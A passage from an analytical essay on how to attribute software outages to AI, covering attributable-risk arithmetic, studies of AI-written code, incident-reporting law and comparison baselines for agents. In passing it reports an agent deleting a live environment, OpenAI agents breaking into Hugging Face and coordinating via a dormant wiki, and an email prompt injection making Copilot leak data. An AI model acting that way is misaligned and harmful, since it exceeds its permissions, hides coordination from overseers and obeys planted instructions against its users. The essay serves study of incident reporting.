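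If there is confounding, the minimum itself may be wrong, because it depends on how often engineers would have failed on the tasks that the AI received. If those tasks were unusually hard and engineers would have failed on 50 of the 2,000, the AI made the difference in at least 10 of its 60 failures, or one sixth. If the tasks were easy and engineers would have failed on only 30, the AI made the difference in at least 30 of its failures, or half.

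### One third or two thirds

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month to its services before it adopts AI, and 2% of them cause an outage, or 20 outages a month. After adopting AI, it makes 2,000 changes a month and 3% cause an outage, or 60 a month. Suppose also that nothing else has changed and that AI prevents no outages.

The relative risk per change is 3/2, so the attributable fraction is one third, or 20 of the company's 60 monthly outages. But the company used to have 20 outages a month. By that comparison, AI accounts for the 40 additional outages, or two thirds of the current total.

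The difference comes from the additional changes. At the old failure rate, 2,000 changes would have caused 40 outages, 20 more than before. The higher failure rate adds another 20. The one-third figure includes only the outages from the higher rate, while the two-thirds figure also includes those from the additional changes.

Someone deciding whether an AI or an engineer should write a change that has to be made anyway needs the number of outages per change, while a customer who wants to know why the service now fails three times as often needs the number per year. Road safety has the same two measures, with deaths per mile measuring how dangerous driving is and deaths per year measuring how many people it kills. The company may reply that the extra changes brought new features and repairs, which is a good argument that AI was worth the outages but doesn't change how many there were.

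AI could make each change safer and still cause more outages. If the failure rate fell to 1.5%, 2,000 changes would cause 30 outages, 50% more than before. With twice as many changes, the rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the total the same. Doubling is a realistic assumption. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase prompted Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls.

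In practice, volume and failure rate are hard to separate. Google Cloud (2025) explains that more changes lead to instability where a company lacks strong controls such as automated testing. If reviewers have twice as many changes to check, they may check each one less carefully, including those that engineers wrote. Suppose engineers' own changes now fail at 3% too. A researcher who compares AI-written with human-written changes in the same month will find a relative risk of 1 and an attributable fraction of zero, although outages have tripled. To see the effect, the researcher would have to compare that month with months before the company adopted AI, or the company with similar ones that don't use it.

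### The same arithmetic in court and in climate science

American courts often have to decide whether a drug or chemical caused a particular person's illness when the illness also occurs without it. In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that causation is more likely than not, a probability above one half. The attributable fraction exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2, so some courts ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk.

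In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the families of two children born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug the mothers had taken. A federal appeals court ruled in 1995 that the families had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the likelihood of such defects if they were to prove their case statistically. None of their statistical experts claimed that it did, and the families lost.

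For the company with 60 outages, this rule would defeat a customer's claim if AI made the difference in one third of the outages and support it if AI made the difference in two thirds. The result could depend entirely on whether the court counts outages from changes that nobody would have made without AI. The rule also compensates either every customer or none. At a relative risk of 1.5, no customer would receive anything, although AI made the difference in 20 outages. At a relative risk of 3, every customer would receive compensation, including the third who would have had an outage anyway.

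The epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticised the rule in 1999 for treating the attributable fraction as the probability of causation, when it may be only the minimum for that probability. A relative risk of 1.5 is compatible with AI having made the difference every time. The customer still has the burden of proof, so a court could reasonably dismiss a claim with no other evidence, but it shouldn't conclude from the relative risk that AI probably made no difference.

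Climate scientists faced a similar problem with single weather events. Heatwaves happened before people burned coal, so nobody can prove that a particular one required global warming. Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen studied the European heatwave of 2003 by running a climate model with and without human influences such as greenhouse gases. They compared how often each version produced a summer hotter than a threshold that only 2003 had exceeded since records began. In 2004 they concluded, with more than 90% confidence, that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer. Their best estimate was that human influence accounted for about three quarters of the risk.

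This was a claim about all summers at least that hot, including that of 2003. Anyone applying the method to outages also has to choose a class of events. Day-long failures of a global email service are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate with any precision. Failed changes of any kind are common enough to count, but most are minor and may have different causes from the rare disasters. Climate scientists can make up for the shortage of extreme events by simulating thousands of summers, because they know the physics, but nobody has a comparable model of the software industry without AI.

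### What studies of AI-assisted code have found

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, runs the best-known survey of how companies build and release software. For *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), it surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA measures instability by the percentage of changes that degrade a service and need a repair, and the percentage of releases that were unplanned fixes for problems users had noticed. Respondents with higher AI adoption reported more instability. From its 2024 survey, DORA had estimated 7.2% more instability for every 25% increase in AI adoption.

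Both the AI use and the failures in this survey are self-reported. Respondents chose a range for the percentage of their changes that fail, and 38% of them put it above 16%, far more than in the company example. To address confounding, DORA draws a diagram of what causes what and, as far as its data allow, compares people who share traits, environment and processes. It can't rule out that an unmeasured difference, such as hurried management, increases both AI use and failures. The researchers now prefer the word "comparisons" to "effects".

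One bias, though, probably makes AI look better than it is. DORA's measure of adoption includes how much people trust AI's output, and someone whose service has failed because of an AI-written change will probably trust it less. That person counts as a weaker adopter with high instability. Google also sells AI coding tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their drawbacks.

DORA published *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) to help companies estimate whether AI pays for itself. According to InfoQ (2026), its sample calculation assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption. The attributable fraction per change would then be one sixth, but DORA tells companies to replace such figures with their own.

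Studies of the code itself avoid the problem of self-reporting. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, studied 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Google's tools recorded whether a person or an AI produced each piece of code as it was written, so the researchers did not have to guess later. For C++ code, they compared changes of similar size from the same month and the same part of the organisation, and accounted for differences between authors or teams where they could.

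Google's engineers reverted (undid) AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Builds, which turn code into a working program, failed about 1.3 times as often with AI-written changes. Reverts are more closely related to outages, because a failed build usually stops a change before it reaches users. But AI-written changes also needed more review, so the low revert rate is due to both the AI and careful reviewers. A company that used the same models without such reviewers might do worse.

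Outside Google, the results vary with the tool. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers 180 million collections of publicly available code. Developers reverted commits (saved sets of changes) by Anthropic's agent Claude Code 32% less often than human commits, but those by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. AI also made the last change to a file before a bug fix less often than one would expect from its share of all commits. The researchers point out that the last change before a fix didn't necessarily cause the bug. This test would also miss a defect like Microsoft's, which was in the code for more than three months, if anyone had edited the same file in the meantime.

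*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, which can stop other programs that rely on the code from working, in 3.45% of 23,333 patches by AI agents and 7.40% of 36,991 patches by humans. The AI rate was 0.47 times the human rate, the same ratio as in the example where the AI made no difference and merely received easier tasks. Task choice alone can therefore produce a gap this large, though the matching ratios don't prove that it did so here. The paper's title also suggests that agents' risk depends on whether they are building something new or maintaining existing code.

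| Source | Outcome | AI rate relative to human rate | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Reverted changes | About 0.9 | None |
| Tran and colleagues | Failed builds | About 1.3 | About 0.23 |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Reverted commits, Claude Code | 0.68 | None |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Reverted commits, OpenHands | 1.34 | 0.25 |
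| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | Potential breaking changes | 0.47 | None |

The last column assumes that there is no confounding and that AI never prevents a failure. "None" means that AI-written changes had the lower rate.

On this evidence, AI-written changes don't generally fail more often than human ones once they reach users. This is compatible with DORA's finding. If AI mainly increases the number of changes and overloads the people who check them, whole teams will report more instability even though their AI-written code looks no worse than their human-written code. DORA favours this kind of explanation, which also fits the fact that heavier AI users reported better code. Nobody has yet tested it with data that track both the number of changes and the failures in the same companies, starting before they adopted AI.

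None of these studies counts outages, and a large outage may need an unusual kind of defect. Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 AI-written commits from 6,299 projects. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue that an automatic code checker could detect, and 22.7% of the issues that Liu tracked were still in the latest version of the code. Some of these could be latent defects, although many will be matters of style. The dataset contains only AI-written commits, so we can't tell from it whether engineers would have left fewer issues.

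### Whether there was anything unusual to explain in November 2026

Whether AI caused an unusual number of outages depends first on whether the number was unusual. When several large American services failed within days of Microsoft's outage, many people suspected a common cause, and some suspected AI. The best public figures come from Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about services. It received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year, according to Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026). But there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

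So there were many more complaints than usual, but no more major outages than usual. The number of reports depends on how many people notice a failure and complain, and one failure of a very popular service can produce millions. Gioino (2026), in *'The whole internet screams at once'*, gives a slightly later figure of 6.4 million US reports in the week to 17 November, four times a typical week. The Microsoft outage produced nearly 3.9 million of them. The remaining 2.5 million or so are still about one and a half times a typical week's total.

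Gioino also reports four large outages that week, each with more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. The average is a little more than one a week. If outages occurred independently at a rate of five every 30 days, about one week in 32 would have four or more, which is once or twice a year. Two other weeks in the past year had even more than four. Large outages therefore seem to cluster somewhat more than chance would predict, perhaps because of holidays or shared suppliers, but a week with four is not extraordinary.

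Unlike Walker, Gioino describes the 30-day count as typical. Apple's outage on 17 November, a day after Walker's figures end, may explain some of the difference. By either account, the month had no excess of outages to attribute to AI. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that "Humans see patterns in everything, regardless of whether they're there". People also started counting because of the bad week, so any count centred on that week looks worse than one over a period chosen in advance.

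Excluding the pandemic years, large outages in Downdetector's American and British data have become rarer since about 2022. AI coding tools spread during the same period, so any outages they added were too few to reverse the decline, though they could have slowed it. Mark Giles, the research director at Downdetector's parent company, described a cycle in banking in which companies launch something new and neglect resilience, outages increase, customers complain, and the companies invest again. Anyone comparing outages before and after AI would have to separate its effect from such cycles.

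These counts are also too small to reveal a moderate effect. Suppose AI increased the number of large outages by a fifth, from five to six a month. Even at five a month, chance would produce three or fewer in about a quarter of months, so one month's count could hardly reveal such an increase. Over a year the totals would be 60 and 72, a difference about as large as chance alone could produce. The quiet month before 17 November is a reason to doubt that AI had suddenly made outages much more common, but it can't show that AI contributed nothing. Downdetector's data don't include causes, so they can't show whether AI was involved in any particular failure.

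### Applying a rate to one outage

Critics of the statistical view object that a rate can't show for certain what happened in a single outage. If AI made the difference in 20 of a company's 60 outages, a customer still doesn't know whether theirs was one of the 20. The average may also be misleading for a particular outage, since AI might account for half of the failures in code that manages locks and none of those in simple configuration changes. A rate for a narrower group of outages is more relevant to the one in question, but there are fewer cases to estimate it from.

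The statistical view's supporters can accept all of this and reply that the other methods don't provide certainty either. In the variant of the Microsoft outage, investigators could trace the failure to lines that the AI wrote. But to tell whether using the AI instead of an engineer made a difference, they would still need to know what an engineer would have written, which no log records. They have to estimate it, and the failure rate of engineers on similar tasks is better evidence than an investigator's intuition. Insurers set premiums this way without knowing which customers will have an accident.

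Investigators should therefore start from the rate and adjust it using evidence about the particular outage. If five experienced engineers examined the July fix and all said they would have written the same faulty lines, the probability that the AI made the difference should fall. If the lines contained a mistake that models often make and people almost never do, the probability should rise well above the average. The general rate hardly matters when investigators have strong evidence of this kind, but it may be all they have when they don't.

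Rates could also test Amazon's claim that Kiro's involvement in the December outage was a coincidence. Suppose agents deleted a live environment by mistake once in every 1,000 comparable tasks, and engineers with ordinary tools once in every 10,000. The relative risk would be 10, and there would be at least a 90% probability that the outage would not have happened without Kiro. If the two rates were about equal, Amazon's claim would be much easier to defend, though still not proven, since agents and engineers might make mistakes on different tasks. Amazon is in a good position to collect and publish both rates.

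## The view that any outage in which AI had a part should be counted

Anyone calculating a failure rate has to decide which outages to count. Supporters of an involvement standard would count every outage in which AI had any part, direct or indirect, and argue about causes afterwards. Several databases and laws define AI incidents in similar-sounding terms, but most of them require more than involvement.

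### The case for counting first

Establishing a cause takes time. Microsoft published its final account a week after its email service recovered, and Amazon never released its internal report on the Kiro outage. A regulator who waits for an agreed cause will hear about many outages late and will never hear about some.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the incident reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act, lists early warning as the first aim. The Commission wants authorities to notice harmful patterns while they are still small. A company whose coding agent deletes a live database may think it was unlucky. If five companies report the same thing in a month, the authority that receives the reports can see a pattern that none of the companies could.

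Reporting involvement also takes little work. An engineer can often tell from a log within minutes whether an agent ran commands on a failed system. Working out whether the system would have failed anyway may take weeks, and a CAST analysis requires interviews with everyone concerned.

A company will also report more readily if reporting isn't an admission that its product was at fault. Under *Article 73* of the AI Act, a provider (the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) must report once it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". For the most powerful general-purpose models, a reasonable suspicion is also enough for a first report, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within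 60 days of resolving the incident, so it can correct an early guess.

Supporters usually want near misses counted too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, and lists finding new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance among the uses of such reports. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and in September OpenAI confirmed that agents had also used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, concludes that the AI Act did not require a report about the wiki, because nobody was seriously harmed and no infrastructure failed. But an early warning system should pick up agents that coordinate where nobody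 expects them to.

### What the definitions demand

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers and editors, who need a rule for what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote a definition for governments in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), and Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" in closely similar terms. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents".

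| Rule | Required link to AI | Required harm, for an outage |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident, Atherton and McGregor | An AI system "is implicated" | Harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience |
| AI incident, OECD | AI's "development, use or malfunction" leads to the harm "directly or indirectly" | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Serious incident, AI Act | An "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system leads to the harm "directly or indirectly" | "Serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure |
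| Duty to report, *Article 73* | A causal link or its "reasonable likelihood" | The same |
| Critical safety incident, SB 53 | For most outages, a very large model must "materially contribute" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |

To decide whether AI was "implicated" in an incident, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI. This is the but-for test with a low standard of proof. The AI's mere presence is not enough, but it need not be the only cause or the main one. The Commission's draft guidance also uses the but-for test, under which a malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. Both rules therefore require a judgment about causation, but they let people make it provisionally, on the evidence available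 in the first days.

The words "in its concrete form" would settle the earlier puzzle, in which an AI's fault freezes the gateway ten minutes before an engineer's fault would have. Without the AI's fault, the outage would have begun later, so that fault is causal. The wording doesn't help when two faults occur simultaneously. On a strict reading neither is causal, although a regulator would presumably want to hear about both.

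"Indirectly" includes cases where a person acts on an AI system's output and that action leads to harm. One of the Commission's examples is a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan. The engineer at Amazon's shop who followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki was in much the same position.

The OECD's word "use" can cover outages in which the AI worked correctly, which the AI Act probably doesn't cover. Suppose an AI tool finds a real bug, engineers hurry to fix it, and the fix brings down a payment network. The outage would most likely not count under the Act, because the tool didn't malfunction and the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. It could still count under the OECD's definition, since the use of an AI system indirectly led to it.

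The draft guidance also excludes harm that results from wrong and unexpected use of the AI. Amazon described the Kiro outage as "user error", and if the engineer switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation, a provider might call that unexpected use. That argument would be weak, because Amazon itself built the setting that turns the requests off.

For outages, the most restrictive word in the AI Act is "irreversible". The Commission's examples include the loss of financial records that nobody can reconstruct and damage to a power substation that takes years to replace. A worldwide email outage lasting a day is serious but reversible, so the Microsoft outage would not qualify under this part of the definition even if an AI model had written the July change. It could still qualify in another way, for example if a hospital lost its communications and a patient died. A provider has two days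 to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission expects an initial report even if the provider doesn't yet know whether the damage is permanent.

The OECD uses "serious and irreversible" only for its category of serious AI incidents. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses "AI hazards" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harm, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, an agent's attempt to delete a database would count if someone cut off its access just in time, but usually not if the agent's own safeguard stopped it. This rule keeps the Incident Database manageable, although a regulator looking for early warnings might want to know how often such safeguards are needed.

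SB 53 is the furthest from an involvement standard. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the reportable incidents are catastrophic harm and a few other events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The catastrophic harm must also result from specified causes, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law expressly excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. An ordinary outage would almost never be reportable, no matter how large a part AI played in it.

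### What companies have to report in December 2026

The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems, Article 73, was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the rules for such systems because the technical standards were not ready. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions. But it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, including those in critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until then, Article 73 is formally in force but applies to practically nothing. Hennis also describes the high-risk reporting rules as not yet live.

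Even after 2027, the duty will not cover most of the AI components that could be involved in an outage. In critical infrastructure, the Act treats AI as high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The Omnibus narrowed this term, and its preamble excludes systems meant solely for automation, efficiency or better performance. An AI system that shuts down a gas pipeline when the pressure rises would count as a safety component, but a coding agent like Kiro normally would not.

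The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under these rules but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the break-in.

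Under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, still see the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the requirements for sharing information are too weak. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and the public learned five days later that the attack came from OpenAI's agents.

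No AI-specific rule in the EU or California would therefore require a company to report an outage like Microsoft's, whether or not AI wrote the defective code. The company may still have to report it as an ordinary outage. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires operators of important services to notify the authorities of severe operational disruption, even if it is reversible.

### Thirty seconds before the crash

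A rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, comes much closer to testing for involvement alone. Since 2021 the agency has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. For systems that assist a human driver, the June 2025 version of the order covers crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflated. The company doesn't have to say whether the automation made a mistake, and such a crash is reportable even if another driver was entirely at fault for running a red light.

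The 30 seconds matter because automation can hand back control just before an impact. In 2022 the agency's investigators described 16 crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact. A rule that covered only automation engaged at impact could have missed many of these crashes. The wider window also removes any advantage a company might gain from a system that switches itself off when a crash is unavoidable.

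A similar rule for outages could require a report if an AI agent had changed a system within, say, a day before it failed. The Kiro outage would count, without anyone first having to decide whether it was user error or AI error. But no time window would suit every role AI can play. In the variant of the Microsoft outage, the model wrote the defect about four months earlier. A window long enough to include it would also include thousands of harmless changes, so to cover code written by AI, the rule would have to require tracing the faulty code back to its source.

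### How ordinary outage reports record causes

Regulators of banks, telephone networks and power grids collected outage reports long before they worried about AI. Their forms usually list cause codes for the company to choose from after it investigates.

Financial firms in the EU report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. In the final report, a firm classifies the root cause as a malicious action, a process failure, a system failure, a human error or an external event, then chooses more detailed codes. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sorts telecom incidents in a similar way, with a separate category for natural phenomena.

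In the United States, telecom companies report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose more specific codes include software design, power failure, planned maintenance and traffic overload. The form has separate fields for the direct cause, the root cause and contributing factors. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees power grid reliability, codes the causes of grid events under headings such as design, equipment, human performance, management and training.

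None of these four lists had a code for AI in the versions used in 2025. The omission is understandable, because the codes describe what kind of thing went wrong, and AI can be involved in nearly every kind. If a model wrote a faulty update for a telephone network, "software design" would be a correct answer on the FCC's form, but the form would not record that AI had written the update.

An agent fits the codes less well. Suppose Kiro had used an engineer's permissions to delete a live environment at each of three banks. The first might report a human error because the engineer let the agent work alone, the second a system failure because a program issued the command, and the third a process failure because nobody had required a second approval. All three reports would be honest, but no one reading them could tell that the same thing had happened at each bank.

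Adding two questions to existing outage forms, one on whether AI was involved and one on its role, would help more than adding a new cause code. A cause code would make a company choose between "AI" and "human error", although both may be true. A coding scheme used by the AI Incident Database already records separately whether tangible harm occurred and whether an AI system was involved. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format for databases of AI incidents in such infrastructure. That would make AI incidents easier to compare, but adding the questions to existing outage forms would also include outages without AI, which anyone calculating a failure rate needs.

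### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, protecting websites from attacks and delivering their pages faster. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. In a report published on the day of the outage, Matthew Prince, its chief executive, explained how this product had brought down much of the network.

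The model bases its scores on features, which are individual traits of a request. A file lists the features to use. Every few minutes, Cloudflare rebuilds this file and sends it to its servers worldwide so that the detector can keep up with new bots. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database used to build the file. The query that builds the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it read more than before and returned duplicate entries.

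The file more than doubled in size and exceeded the bot detector's fixed limit of 200 features. The limit was meant to save memory and was far above the roughly 60 features normally in use. The program that loaded the file couldn't handle the error, so it crashed. Because it ran inside the proxy, the software that handles customers' web traffic, visitors to many websites saw error pages from about 11:20.

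The cause was hard to find because the database change was still spreading from one machine to the next. Every five minutes, Cloudflare produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which machine ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. At first the engineers suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the creation of new files and then installed an old one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and everything was working again by 17:06. Prince called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

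No step in this chain involved a wrong prediction by a model. A plain list of blocked addresses could have outgrown a fixed limit in the same way. But some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. On that version, the detector failed to calculate scores properly and gave every request a zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block likely bots turned away real visitors. To those visitors, it would have looked as if an AI system had mistaken them for bots, although the zeros were not the model's predictions.

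| Rule | Does the outage count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident, Atherton and McGregor | Arguable | Whether the file and the program that loads it are part of the AI system |
| AI incident, OECD | Probably | An AI system malfunctioned and disrupted infrastructure |
| Serious incident, AI Act | No | The disruption was reversible |
| Critical safety incident, SB 53 | No | No very large model was involved, and the harm was of the wrong kind |
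| A 30-second rule adapted to outages | Yes | The detector was running when the network failed |
| Ordinary cause codes | Yes, as a software or process failure | The codes do not mention AI |

The AI Incident Database's criteria are the hardest to apply to Cloudflare's outage. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its databases and rules, and the oversized file would not have existed without the bot detector. The outage also went well beyond the routine downtime that they normally exclude. But they exclude a case in which an AI project exposed employees' data through ordinary access controls, because no AI component caused the exposure. The outage could similarly be seen as an ordinary software failure that happened to occur in an AI product.

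I think the Cloudflare outage should be included because the crash happened in the program that runs the detector. In the excluded case, AI was only the company's reason for collecting the data. Cloudflare's model also needs frequently updated features, which is why a faulty file could reach the whole network within minutes. But an editor could exclude the outage without misreading the guide.

Under the AI Act, the outage was not a serious incident because it did no permanent damage, and the size of AI's part in it made no difference. The detector's failure was a cause by the Commission's but-for test, and the Commission's draft guidance lists "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction. If the outage had permanently destroyed financial records, it would have met the definition of a serious incident, even with AI playing the same small part. Even then, and with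 the high-risk rules in force, Cloudflare might have had no duty to report it, because the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components.

The adapted 30-second rule also gives a clear answer, but it isn't useful because the detector scores traffic all the time. The detector would have been running during almost any Cloudflare outage, including one that began with a cut cable. For a car, it is informative to know whether automation was on, because drivers switch it on and off. For a model that never stops running, a better test would be whether the failed component was part of the AI system or depended on its output.

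### Central and trivial roles in one count

One objection is that an involvement standard gives the same weight to very different events. Kiro reportedly chose to delete a live environment, while Cloudflare's outage happened because a model's data file was too long, through no fault of the model. If both count as "AI outages", the total is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. The problem grows as AI spreads. When models write most of a company's code, almost every failure there will have AI somewhere in its history, and the count may end up mainly measuring how much AI people use.

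This view also has a practical drawback. The Commission warns in its draft guidance that without a filter for serious incidents, authorities would receive a flow of reports that require no action. Staff who read hundreds of reports about misfiled data may miss the one about an agent that disabled its own monitoring.

Supporters reply that a list of incidents is where an investigation starts. For example, the road-safety regulator investigating Tesla's Autopilot collected reports of 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, insufficient data or Autopilot not having been engaged. It sorted the remaining 467 by what had happened. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. The investigation led Tesla to recall more than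 two million cars in December 2023 and add stronger controls to keep drivers attentive.

About half of the initial list was therefore irrelevant, but the list was still useful. If the agency had accepted only crashes in which the manufacturer agreed that Autopilot was at fault, it might have had very few to study. The pattern also concerned how drivers and automation worked together, which would have been hard to see in any single crash.

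Counting every outage in which AI had a part works well for a regulator that can demand data and has investigators to sort it. It works less well for a public database that depends mostly on news reports, and worse still for a headline that gives only the total. Such counts need at least a field for AI's role, with separate values for an agent that issued the harmful command, a model that wrote the faulty code, a model whose supporting software failed, and a tool that found the bug people were fixing. A second field should record how good the evidence is. Kiro would then appear as an agent that issued a harmful command, according to anonymous sources, and Cloudflare as a failure of supporting software, according to the company. Readers who consider Cloudflare's case trivial could leave it out.

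Filling in these fields still takes more work than ticking a box, and for AI-written code it can be hard to know whether to tick even that. A company that, unlike Google, doesn't record where each piece of code came from may be unable to tell, months later, whether a person or an AI wrote the line that failed. An involvement standard would therefore miss some of the outages it is meant to count, unless companies start keeping those records before an outage happens.

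## What the AI should be compared with, and how a rerun can test it

To judge what difference AI made to an outage, an investigator has to imagine something else in its place, called the comparison baseline. Much of the disagreement about AI's part in outages comes from people having different baselines in mind. With AI agents, investigators can sometimes run the same task again instead of only imagining the alternative.

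### One deletion and five baselines

Suppose a company asks an agent with an engineer's full permissions to fix a fault in its billing service. The agent deletes the live environment to rebuild it, and billing stops for half a day. This hypothetical case resembles the reports about Kiro.

| The agent compared with | Did the agent cause the outage? | Who would favour this comparison |
|---|---|---|
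| No action | Yes, unless the original fault would have stopped billing anyway | Customers who lost the service |
| A careful engineer with the same permissions | Probably, because a careful engineer would have built a replacement before deleting anything | A court or insurer asking whether the company took reasonable care |
| An ordinary script | Yes if the script repairs the environment in place, no if it also deletes and rebuilds | The agent's vendor, if such scripts often delete too |
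| Another model | Yes if the other model rarely deletes, hardly if it deletes about as often | A buyer choosing between agents, or a vendor whose rivals do no better |
| The same agent behind an approval step | The missing approval made the difference, if a reviewer would have rejected the plan | Safety engineers, or a vendor who blames the customer's settings |

Amazon's argument that any developer tool could have caused the same problem relies on comparing the agent with a script or an engineer. The comparison with an approval step instead keeps the agent in place and adds a reviewer. If a vendor shows that the reviewer would have stopped the deletion, it has shown that the missing approval was a but-for cause of the outage, but the agent's command can also be a but-for cause.

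The baseline also matters when AI only wrote code. In the variant of the Microsoft outage, the AI model's July change was a cause if the alternative was to leave the earlier gateway problem alone, because the defect would not have existed without the change. If an engineer would have written the fix instead, the answer depends on whether the engineer would have made the same locking mistake.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A regulator thinking of restricting agents should compare them with the engineers and scripts that would replace them, while a buyer should compare them with other agents. For an account of what happened, the best baseline is what the company would have done that day without the agent, which may be worse than what a careful engineer would have done. The company's records from before it adopted the agent can show who used to do such repairs and how. Investigators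 should choose the baseline before they test anything, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want.

Experts disagree about baselines even in much smaller failures. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the logs of 289 runs by teams of AI agents. They marked each step they thought led to failure and described what the agent should have done instead. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst, for example, expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Both had the complete log, so more evidence would not have settled their disagreement.

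### The records an investigator needs

To test a baseline, an investigator needs to know the conditions the agent was working under. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request or excessive permissions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. They use this term without assuming that agents think like people. They also list records that would confirm or rule out each group of causes.

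The table lists the most important of these records. It also includes code authorship and the approver's view, which the Microsoft and Kiro cases show are necessary.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Whether a person or an AI wrote each change | Whether AI was in the chain at all |
| Prompts, and everything the agent read | Whether someone asked for the harmful step or a document suggested it |
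| Time-stamped log of commands and results | Which action did the damage |
| Exact model version and settings | Which agent to run again |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | What an engineer or script in its place could have done |
| State of the systems before the action | What to restore |
| What the approver saw before agreeing | Whether the approval was a real check |

Outsiders rarely have such records. In 2025, researchers reported that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden instructions from its user's or had recognised them and complied anyway. Each problem would need a different fix. The model's written reasoning could help investigators work out which occurred, although it isn't always reliable.

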